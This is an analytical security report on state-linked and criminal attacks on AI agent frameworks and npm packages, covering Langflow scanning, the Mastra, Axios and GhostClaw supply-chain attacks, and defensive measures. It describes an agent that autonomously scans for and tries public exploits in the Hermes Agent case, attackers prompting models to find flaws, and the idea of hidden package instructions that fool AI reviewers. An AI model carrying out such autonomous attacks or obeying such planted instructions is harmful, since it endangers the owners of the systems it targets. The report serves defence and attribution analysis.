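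Oasis Security published screenshots for each of the five flaws, all labelled as evidence of reconnaissance. It does not say how many of the 12,000 systems ran Langflow. In the successful attacks it describes, the attackers instead ran scripts that guessed passwords for Outlook Web Access, Microsoft's email login page, at organisations in Egypt, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. They got working credentials for an Egyptian firefighting company. About 200 files on the server included passport records, salaries and credit card data from an Egyptian aviation organisation. Oasis Security doesn't connect the theft of this data to Langflow.

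Securitricks and SOC Prime both mention exploitation, but neither says which flaws the attackers successfully exploited or against whom. None of these accounts names an organisation that MuddyWater broke into through Langflow.

Another reason for caution is that exploiting the flaw requires a logged-in Langflow user to open a malicious web page, and Oasis Security describes no such page among the files. If a server still had automatic login on, the attackers could have got in without tricking a user. That break-in would have succeeded because of the login setting, even if the attackers had found the server while scanning for CVE-2025-34291.

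The scanning is therefore well supported. The claim that attackers successfully exploited the flaw depends on Ctrl-Alt-Intel's analysis, as The Hacker News reported it. There is no named victim or public account of what the attackers did on a Langflow server.

CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 21 May, 78 days after Ctrl-Alt-Intel's report, and gave federal agencies until 4 June to fix it. The listing confirms that CISA had evidence of exploitation, but a KEV entry does not identify the attacker or necessarily mean that an attack succeeded. On the same day, CISA listed a flaw in Trend Micro's Apex One security software, and The Hacker News quotes Trend Micro as having seen "at least one instance of an attempt" to exploit it.

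### What Google reported in May

Some attackers use Gemini, so Google can observe them in a way that most security companies cannot. Its report of 11 May 2026 draws on those observations and on investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business.

According to the report, the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVEs and check whether published attack code worked. Google concluded that this gave the group a larger collection of working exploits than it could practically manage without AI.

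These flaws were already public. Google does not name the products involved, so they could include Langflow or OpenClaw, but the report gives no reason to think so.

Google says "actors" were experimenting with OpenClaw and a similar tool called OneClaw alongside deliberately vulnerable test systems. Security students practise on such systems, and attackers can use them to test an exploit before trying it on a real victim. Google thought the attackers wanted to make AI-generated attack code more reliable.

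The attackers used OpenClaw to run their tests. The flaws were in the practice systems, and the attackers were not looking for flaws in OpenClaw itself. Google describes this activity directly after its passage on APT45 but does not say that APT45 was using OpenClaw.

Google Threat Intelligence Group also describes a clearer case, in which a group with suspected links to China used two agent-based hacking tools, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. A separate memory system kept track of what Hexstrike had found out about the target, so that Hexstrike could decide which scanning program to run next. Strix used several agents to look for vulnerabilities and check that they were real. Google doesn't say whether the attackers got in.

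Some groups looked for unknown flaws in other kinds of software. UNC2814, one of the groups in Google's section on Chinese and North Korean activity, told Gemini to act as a security expert and examine a router's built-in software for a flaw that would let an attacker run code without logging in. Other attackers tried a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that contained information from more than 85,000 old vulnerability cases from WooYun, a Chinese bug-reporting platform. The plugin was supposed to help the model notice similar mistakes in new code.

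Google's report describes only one working exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and it came from criminals. Their script bypassed two-factor authentication in an unnamed open-source tool for managing computers, but they needed a valid password to use it. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped, partly because the script contained a severity score that the model had made up.

That flaw was a wrong assumption about trust that a developer had written into the code. Conventional scanners tend to miss such mistakes, but language models can find them by inferring what the developer intended. Many of OpenClaw's advisories describe similar mistakes. A state-linked group that used these methods on OpenClaw would probably find flaws, as hundreds of independent researchers already have.

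### Evidence of states searching framework code

Such a search would be hard to detect. Anyone can download an open-source project's code and examine it on their own machine, and the maintainers would have a record only of the download. Outsiders would learn of the search only if the group used a model from an AI company that kept logs, exposed its own files, as MuddyWater did, or used a flaw it found in an attack that someone investigated.

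According to a machine-written summary of his AI Engineer talk, Steinberger said that "real threats exist from nation-states attempting to hack users". His example was GhostClaw, malware that reached people through fake packages and that he thought was probably North Korean. *OpenClaw's Hypergrowth* also connects his remark to malware that imitated a download. He was therefore talking about attacks on people trying to install OpenClaw, which do not require any flaw in its code. AI Engineer's own page for the talk treats deceptive packages separately from flaws in the program and does not mention states.

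Steinberger's later blog post for OpenClaw discusses why so many people report flaws but doesn't mention state researchers. However, maintainers see only the reports people send them, and a government that found a useful flaw would have good reason to keep it secret.

The table grades each item by how well it supports the claim that states search agent frameworks for unknown flaws.

| Source | Observation | Support for the claim |
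|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group on UNC2814 | Prompts seeking unknown flaws in router software | Indirect: the method would also work on a framework |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group on APT45 | Thousands of prompts about public flaws in unnamed products | Weak |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group on OpenClaw | Unnamed attackers using it with practice systems | None: OpenClaw was the tool |
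| Oasis Security on Langflow | Scans for a flaw published months earlier | None: the flaw was already known |
| Steinberger's talk | Fake packages aimed at users | None: the attack did not use a flaw in OpenClaw |

Flare's suggestion that government hackers were watching agent platforms would rank below all of Google's findings, because Flare published no observation to support it.

None of these sources identifies a flaw in an agent framework that a state-linked group discovered. Some groups may have found one and kept it secret, but they may also have little need for one. Cyber Command noted that MuddyWater exploits publicly reported flaws, and Securitricks describes the group as quick to adopt public attack code. By late August, attackers had exploited at least 13 known flaws in Langflow alone, and many owners had not installed the fixes. A secret flaw in OpenClaw might also not stay secret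 for long, because so many other people are searching the same code.

State-linked hackers can also get into software by tricking its maintainers, without finding a flaw in the code. According to SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Target High-Profile Node.js Maintainers*, the hackers behind an attack on the Axios package have tried to trick maintainers of other JavaScript projects.

### The Hermes Agent operator

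An attacker's language and location are often the first things investigators learn, but they do not always indicate a government's involvement, as a case that Unit 42 investigated shows. The case also involved three of the four acts: the attacker used one agent framework as a tool, scanned for installations of another and tried to exploit a known flaw in the second.

The attacker spoke Chinese, went by the names knaithe and KnYuan, and ran Hermes Agent, an open-source framework from Nous Research, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker sent instructions through Telegram, much as an OpenClaw user would. Unit 42 learned all this because the agent, responding to one instruction, mistakenly started a file server in the attacker's home folder, which put the attacker's keys, target lists and session logs on the public internet.

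In a session logged on 7 May 2026, the agent worked without any recorded human input after the initial task. It downloaded public attack code for CVE-2026-33017, the Langflow flaw that attackers had exploited within 20 hours of its disclosure. It then used FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected devices, to find 84 Langflow servers. Unit 42 reports that one of them ran a vulnerable version, although the model's notes list three.

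The attack failed because it needed either automatic login or the identifier of a public flow, and neither was available on the server. It might have succeeded against a server that kept Langflow's default settings. In its notes, the model estimated the number of exploitable servers as "probably 0" and recommended looking for a more widespread flaw.

The agent then compared ten product families and chose n8n, partly because attack code for it was popular on GitHub. FOFA listed 25,209 n8n servers in China. The agent sampled about 100, checked the versions of roughly 40 and found three vulnerable. The attack needed an upload form open to anyone, but the forms the agent found required a login. The agent scanned more than 50 other Chinese servers without finding a suitable one, and the recovered session ends there.

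The attacker had more success working manually with conventional tools. They took data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, which companies use for remote access, and ran commands on 11 servers hosting Marimo, a programming notebook.

Unit 42 placed the attacker in Zhuhai, a city in southern China, partly through a public GitHub account. The account's owner maintained a tool called 1DayNews, which collects announcements of serious flaws from 17 sources, uses DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones and sends alerts over Telegram. Unit 42 described the attacker as an "opportunistic exploit operator" and did not claim any link to the Chinese government.

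One part of the case looks like espionage, though it could also be the work of a criminal who hoped to sell access to a government network. The attacker targeted a government body in Malaysia for several days, adjusted the attack to extract as much data as possible and later returned through a proxy to hide their address. They searched the stolen data for login cookies, which would be useful to a spy or a criminal.

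Other evidence makes state involvement less likely. The agent indiscriminately attacked servers inside China, which a government team would have reason to avoid. Running a public GitHub project would also be an odd choice for a secret operation, although the files don't rule out a freelancer who does both private and government work.

The attacker's use of Chinese models and a Chinese search engine adds almost nothing to the evidence of a state link, because anyone can use them. Unit 42 thought the attacker preferred DeepSeek because it had few safety controls. The attacker had also tried American models, and OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was connected to the campaign.

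Unit 42 published far more about this person than Google did about the group that used Hexstrike and Strix, yet only Google suggested a link to the Chinese state. Google may have had other evidence, such as servers or malware from earlier attacks, but outsiders can't check it. Investigators would need similar evidence, or evidence of official orders or payments, to show that a government was behind the Hermes Agent attacks, and Unit 42 reported none.

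## State-linked attacks through packages and fake downloads

An attacker can reach an agent framework's users without finding a flaw in the framework's own code, because the framework depends on packages that other people maintain. OpenClaw and Mastra get these packages from npm, the public registry for JavaScript. Anyone who controls a package can run code on the machines of people who install it.

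An attacker can get that control in several ways:

- take over a maintainer's account and publish a harmful version of the real package;
- add a harmful package to the list of other packages that a trusted one needs, known as its dependencies;
- publish a package with a similar name and wait for people to install the wrong one.

npm packages can also contain an install script. In the attacks described below, npm ran this script as soon as it had downloaded the package, so victims did not have to open the program or use the package in their own code.

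### How attackers poisoned Mastra

The attack on Mastra in June 2026 combined all three methods. The main first-hand account is Microsoft's *Postinstall payload inside Mastra npm supply chain compromise* (2026). Mastra published its own incident report, which Penligent's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond* summarises. Together they give this sequence, with times in UTC:

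1. A Mastra maintainer received a message from a LinkedIn account that someone had already compromised. During a call, the maintainer clicked a suspicious link, and the attackers obtained a token for publishing Mastra's packages.
2. At 07:05 on 16 June, the attackers published easy-day-js, a copy of the popular date library dayjs. This first version was harmless.
3. At 01:01 on 17 June, they published a second version with a malicious install script.
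4. From 01:12, they used the stolen token to publish new versions of Mastra's packages, which now listed easy-day-js as a dependency.
5. When developers installed or updated Mastra, npm downloaded easy-day-js as well and ran its script.

The new Mastra versions listed easy-day-js 1.11.21, which was harmless, or any later compatible version as a dependency. npm therefore installed 1.11.22, which contained the malware. A reviewer who checked only the listed version would have found ordinary date code. Mastra's public source code on GitHub also looked normal, because the attackers had uploaded their versions straight to npm.

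Mastra required its maintainers to use multi-factor authentication, but its settings let anyone with a publishing token skip that step. Accounts differ on whose token was used. Snyk's *A forgotten contributor account compromised the entire Mastra npm package scope* attributes it to a former contributor whose access Mastra had never revoked, and Choda (2026) still gave that version in late September. According to Penligent, Mastra's report identifies the person as a current employee. Mastra should know best who works there. If the person was a current employee, revoking former contributors' access would not have prevented the attack.

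### How many packages and how many downloads

Mastra counted 116 malicious packages published with the stolen token. Makari counted 141 in *Over 140 Popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack*. The often-quoted figure of 144 comes from the security company JFrog, which found 143 Mastra packages and added easy-day-js to the total. Penligent explains that the counts differ because researchers looked at the registry at different times and did not all count the same things.

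Mastra noticed the attack at 03:45, about two and a half hours after the first malicious release. It briefly lost access to some of its own packages during the removal. By 06:57 it had removed 110 versions and marked the other six as deprecated, which warns people against using them but does not delete them. The attack therefore lasted just under six hours.

Published download figures reflect Mastra's normal popularity, not how many people installed the malware. Makari gives 918,000 downloads a week for Mastra's core package. Likhith's *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives more than 1.1 million a week for all the affected packages. At that rate, people and automated systems would download them about 39,000 times in six hours. Wiz's *Mastra packages trojanized with malicious dependency* gives 28 million a month, or more than 220,000 in six hours. The number of infected machines was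 probably far below either estimate, since one installation downloads several Mastra packages and many projects would have kept their existing versions.

### What the malware did and why Microsoft blamed North Korea

The install script downloaded a second program, started it in the background and deleted itself. The second program worked on Windows, macOS and Linux, and started again whenever the user logged in. It sent the attackers a list of installed software, the user's browser history and the names of any cryptocurrency wallets it recognised from a list of 166 browser extensions, then waited for commands. Deleting Mastra did not remove the program, because it had copied itself elsewhere.

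According to Penligent, two teams that analysed the recovered code found that it listed cryptocurrency wallets but did not copy their contents, although Snyk described the malware as a cryptocurrency stealer. The attackers could still have sent more code to a machine that looked worth stealing from. Microsoft saw them do something similar on Windows machines. They installed another backdoor, set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore a system folder, and set up a service with full control of the computer. The attack therefore had victims, though Microsoft does not say how many.

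On 19 June, two days after the attack, Microsoft attributed it with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly steals cryptocurrency. Microsoft based this on the group's use of the same Windows backdoor, methods and servers in earlier campaigns.

Outsiders can check part of this. Google's researchers had already described malware from the March attack on Axios, another npm package, and attributed that attack to North Korea. On Windows, both backdoors hid in a file called system.bat, started through an entry named "MicrosoftUpdate" and identified themselves as Internet Explorer 8. Another attacker could have copied those details, because Google had published them more than two months earlier. Reused servers are harder to fake, but the public has to rely on Microsoft's records for that evidence.

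### The attack on Axios

Programs use Axios to send web requests, and developers download it more than 100 million times a week. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the lead maintainer's account of how the attackers got in.

About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as a company's founder contacted the maintainer and invited him to a Slack workspace. It had the company's branding, channels with LinkedIn posts, and what he later took to be fake profiles of staff and other open-source developers. The attackers then arranged a Microsoft Teams meeting that seemed to include several people. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. The update he installed was malware, which the attackers used to steal his npm credentials.

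The timetable closely resembles the later attack on Mastra:

| Step (UTC) | Axios | Mastra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless version of the fake dependency | 30 March, 05:57 | 16 June, 07:05 |
| Malicious version of the dependency | 30 March, 23:59 | 17 June, 01:01 |
| First poisoned release of the real package | 31 March, 00:21 | 17 June, 01:12 |
| Poisoned releases removed or deprecated | 31 March, 03:15 | 17 June, 06:57 |

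In both cases the attackers published a harmless version of the fake package about 18 hours before the malicious one, which gave the package a short history. In the Axios attack, the fake package was called plain-crypto-js and imitated a real encryption library.

Users noticed within the hour and reported the problem on GitHub, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. According to Socket's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026), another member of the project could not remove the attackers' access because the stolen account had higher permissions than his. He contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions just under three hours after the first one appeared.

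In *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) attributed the attack to a group that Google calls UNC1069. The malware was a new version of WAVESHAPER, a backdoor that Google had previously linked to the group. The two versions shared unusual details, such as the folder where they saved further programs. Someone had also connected to the attackers' server through a VPN machine that UNC1069 had used before.

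ThreatBook's *Lazarus Group Poisons Axios* blames Lazarus, a well-known North Korean hacking group. This is consistent with the attribution to UNC1069, which ThreatBook considers part of Lazarus. ThreatBook's analysis is only partly independent, because it could not obtain the original WAVESHAPER and compared the new malware with Google's published description. But it also found similarities to malware from a Lazarus campaign it had investigated itself in 2025. Microsoft blames Sapphire Sleet, its name for a group that overlaps with UNC1069. The attribution of the Axios attack is therefore well supported.

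### How the Axios malware reached OpenClaw

OpenClaw did not use Axios directly. According to AI Engineer, Steinberger said in April that the poisoned version had reached the project through its Microsoft Teams or Slack integration.

ChainCatcher's *Slow Fog* relays a more specific warning from the security company SlowMist. OpenClaw 2026.3.28 had an optional dependency that accepted a range of Axios versions, so people who installed this release with the usual npm command during the attack could have received the malicious one. People who built OpenClaw from source were safe because the project's lockfile, which records the exact version of each dependency, specified an older Axios. The warning is consistent with Steinberger's explanation but doesn't confirm it, because it doesn't name the integration.

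ThreatBook's *OpenClaw Users at Risk* provides the best evidence that the attack affected OpenClaw users. The company's security software detected the malware running while people installed OpenClaw on Windows and Mac computers. ThreatBook later wrote that "a number of users" had been infected while installing OpenClaw and related software. It gave no figure and did not describe any stolen data or money, so the extent of the harm is unknown.

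*Axios Targeted by "Command Blitz"* (2026), by the Chinese security company Antiy, lists OpenClaw users as exposed from 08:00 to 12:00 on 31 March but doesn't give a time zone. If these are Beijing times, the period is midnight to 04:00 UTC, which matches the time of the attack.

Two packages based on OpenClaw also carried the malware: @shadanai/openclaw, a modified copy of OpenClaw, and @qqbrowser/openclaw-qbot. Socket thinks their developers probably included the poisoned Axios by accident because it was the newest version when they built the packages. npm's removal of the bad Axios versions did not make these packages safe, because the malware was already inside them.

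### GhostClaw, the fake OpenClaw installer

The attackers behind GhostClaw published their own npm package, @openclaw-ai/openclawai, and described it as an OpenClaw installer, so they did not need to hijack anyone's account. In *GhostClaw Unmasked*, Palas (2026) analysed the package for JFrog in March.

The package added a command called "openclaw" to the victim's computer. When the victim ran it, they saw progress bars and messages like those of a real installer, followed by a request for their system password. The malware checked the password against the operating system and, if it was wrong, asked again up to four more times. Meanwhile, it downloaded a larger program that could take:

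- saved passwords, payment cards and login cookies from browsers;
- cryptocurrency wallets, and files containing the phrases that unlock them;
- keys for cloud services, code repositories and remote servers;
- Apple Notes and iMessage history, if the user granted access to the whole disk;
- settings and credentials from OpenClaw and two similar agents, ZeroClaw and PicoClaw.

It could also copy a victim's browser profile and open it for the attacker, who could then use the victim's accounts without logging in. It checked the clipboard every three seconds for private keys, API keys, wallet addresses and the phrases that unlock wallets. An OpenClaw user with an infected computer could lose their own accounts and those they had connected to the agent.

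Steinberger said GhostClaw was probably North Korean, but Palas names no group or country and gives no number of victims. The servers and file names that Palas lists do not appear in Google's list for the Axios attack. GhostClaw also sent stolen data through the messaging service Telegram, whereas the Axios malware reported to the attackers' own server. These differences do not rule out North Korea, because it has several hacking groups. But ordinary thieves often target cryptocurrency too, so the attribution to North Korea is still only Steinberger's opinion.

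### Amazon's case for one group behind several attacks

AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* argues that the group behind the Axios attack had been compromising npm packages for at least a year. It links the group to attacks on three other packages:

- In March 2025, the attackers added malware to a little-used package called typo-crypto. Amazon thinks this was a test.
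- In September 2025, they compromised debug and chalk, two very popular packages. AWS cites an estimate by Wiz that this affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

Amazon found the typo-crypto attack by investigating an internet domain connected to the Axios attackers. It also compared the malware's code, the servers that controlled it and the attackers' methods. It concluded with medium confidence that the same North Korean group was responsible for all the incidents, a weaker judgment than Microsoft's on Mastra.

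The published evidence is incomplete. AWS lists a domain, an internet address and file fingerprints for typo-crypto, so other researchers can check that case. It gives no such details for debug and chalk, which were much more important. The similarities it mentions include malicious packages and install scripts, but those are common in npm attacks, and GhostClaw had both. Reused code and servers would be much stronger evidence if AWS published the comparison. In August, AWS corrected its post to say that the attackers had tricked a maintainer in the debug, chalk and Axios cases, but not necessarily in the typo-crypto case.

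Much of the post was already known. As AWS acknowledges, Google had attributed the Axios attack to North Korea on the day it happened. The link to the three earlier packages is new.

AWS also states that attackers are "beginning to probe AI-based code systems", but its post does not describe any case of the North Korean group doing so. It discusses two risks from attackers in general. One is "slopsquatting", in which an attacker notices that AI coding assistants recommend a package that does not exist, and then publishes malware under that name. The other is hiding instructions in a package to persuade an AI reviewer that it is safe, which AWS expects to become more common. Both risks matter for agents that install software without asking anyone.

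### The criminal attack on LiteLLM

Criminals use the same methods. In March 2026, shortly before the Axios attack, a group called TeamPCP poisoned packages associated with LiteLLM, a Python library that lets developers use many companies' language models through one interface. The group also attacked the security tools Trivy and Checkmarx. According to Larsen and colleagues, TeamPCP installed a program that stole credentials, and the stolen credentials helped the group extort money from victims.

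Someone who installed a poisoned package would start by removing the malware and replacing every key on the machine, whichever group was responsible. Both groups wanted money, so motive does not distinguish them. Reused malware and infrastructure link the Axios attack to North Korea. On the first day, Socket looked for a connection between the Axios attack and TeamPCP and found none.

Secrets stolen in one attack could still be used in another. Larsen and colleagues warn that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets may be in circulation after the two campaigns. If some are publishing tokens, anyone who buys or finds them could poison more packages.

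### Why these attacks are missing from vulnerability counts

A project's advisories describe mistakes in its own code. In the Mastra and Axios attacks, the maintainers' code was sound, but the attackers published malicious packages under the projects' names. Orca Security therefore thought the Axios attack was unlikely to get a CVE number. Phoenix Security's *axios Backdoored on npm* confirmed that the attack had none at the time and pointed out that security scanners searching for CVE numbers would miss it.

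Without a CVE number, an attack cannot get a CVSS score from the NVD, an EPSS estimate or an entry in the KEV catalog. Orca Security rated the Axios attack "critical" but gave no numerical score. A score would not have helped much, because the attackers had already acted. Users needed to know whether they had installed the package during those three hours.

Other databases do record malicious packages. GitLab's *GMS-2026-68* (2026) covers the modified copy of OpenClaw, and Amazon had the typo-crypto malware added to the OSV database under a number beginning with MAL. But these records are filed under the package that carried the malware, so the Axios attack is listed under Axios and GhostClaw under the name of the fake installer. A search for OpenClaw's own advisories would miss both, even though they put OpenClaw users at risk. Advisories about plugins and skills, by contrast, mostly concern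 flaws in how OpenClaw installs or loads them.

In its entry, GitLab advises people to treat the modified copy of OpenClaw as "entirely malicious", but if Socket is right, the copy's developers were also victims of the Axios attack.

### Fixing versions in place

A lockfile created before an attack protects a project as long as the installer follows it, which is why people who built OpenClaw from source avoided the malicious Axios. For automated builds, *The Hidden Blast Radius of the Axios Compromise* (Nassri, 2026) recommends the command "npm ci", which installs exactly what the lockfile lists.

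Lockfiles do not help most people who install a finished program, because npm does not include them in the packages it distributes. Asking for an exact version of the program is not enough either. The people covered by SlowMist's warning had requested OpenClaw 2026.3.28 specifically, but npm still chose the newest permitted version of Axios.

Nassri found the same problem in other agent software. The automation tool n8n itself specified a safe version of Axios, but several of its dependencies accepted newer ones. Many MCP servers, small programs that connect agents to tools and data, also accepted the poisoned version. People often start these servers with npx, a command that can download a program and its dependencies each time it runs. Nassri advises installing the servers once in a separate folder with a lockfile and running them from there without allowing new downloads.

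Developers could avoid some of this by requiring exact versions of their packages' dependencies. Most don't, because two packages that required slightly different versions of the same library would each need a separate copy. Developers would also have to publish a new release whenever a flaw was fixed in a dependency.

### Protecting the right to publish

Axios and Mastra normally published releases through an automated process on GitHub, which was safer because it proved its identity to npm each time and did not need a permanent password. But both projects still had long-lived tokens that worked without this process. United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* explains that npm uses the token when both methods are available. This is why the Axios maintainer was confused after the attack, when he wrote that he had "2fa / mfa on practically everything".

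Removing the old tokens closes this route, and Mastra has since stopped its packages from accepting tokens that skip multi-factor authentication. An attacker who controls a maintainer's computer might still be able to add malicious code through the normal release process, but the change would appear in the project's public code, where others could notice it.

The missing link to GitHub is also a warning sign. Microsoft found the Mastra attack because someone had published the new version by hand, using an anonymous email address, after a long series of automated releases. Installers could refuse such a release until a second maintainer approved it.

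### Waiting before installing updates

Some installers, such as pnpm (an alternative to npm's own), can ignore releases younger than an age the user sets. A one-day wait would have blocked both poisoned versions of Axios, as well as the 110 Mastra releases that the company removed. The attackers published harmless first versions of the fake dependencies, but these would not have helped them, because the wait applies to each version separately.

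Waiting works only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime, but the finder doesn't have to be a victim. Socket's automatic scanner flagged the malicious plain-crypto-js within seven minutes of its release, before the attackers had published the poisoned version of Axios.

The main disadvantage is that security fixes also arrive late. Attackers tried to exploit one Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure, so a company that always waited a day could have been attacked before installing the fix. It makes sense to delay routine updates but let someone approve an urgent fix immediately.

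A short wait is also much less useful against a patient attacker. AWS describes attackers who maintain a useful package for months before adding malware, and packages that stay harmless until the attacker changes a file on another server, which can make every installed copy dangerous without a new release.

### Blocking install scripts

Users can tell npm not to run install scripts, which would have stopped the malware in the Axios and Mastra attacks from starting. Some legitimate packages need these scripts, so a team that blocks them has to make exceptions. An attacker could also get around the block by putting the malicious code in the package's main code, which would run when the program started.

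Blocking scripts would not reliably have stopped GhostClaw, because victims ran the fake installer and typed in their passwords themselves. The best protection was to copy the package name from OpenClaw's official instructions and be suspicious of any npm package that asks for a system password.

A later check can come back clean even if someone did install a poisoned package. The Axios malware deleted its install script and replaced the file that mentioned it, so the folder looked normal afterwards. Reinstalling the program would also fetch safe versions, because npm had removed the bad ones. According to ThreatBook, any machine with a plain-crypto-js folder should be treated as infected, even if the folder's contents look harmless. Owners then need to replace every key and password that was on the machine, including those they had given to an agent.
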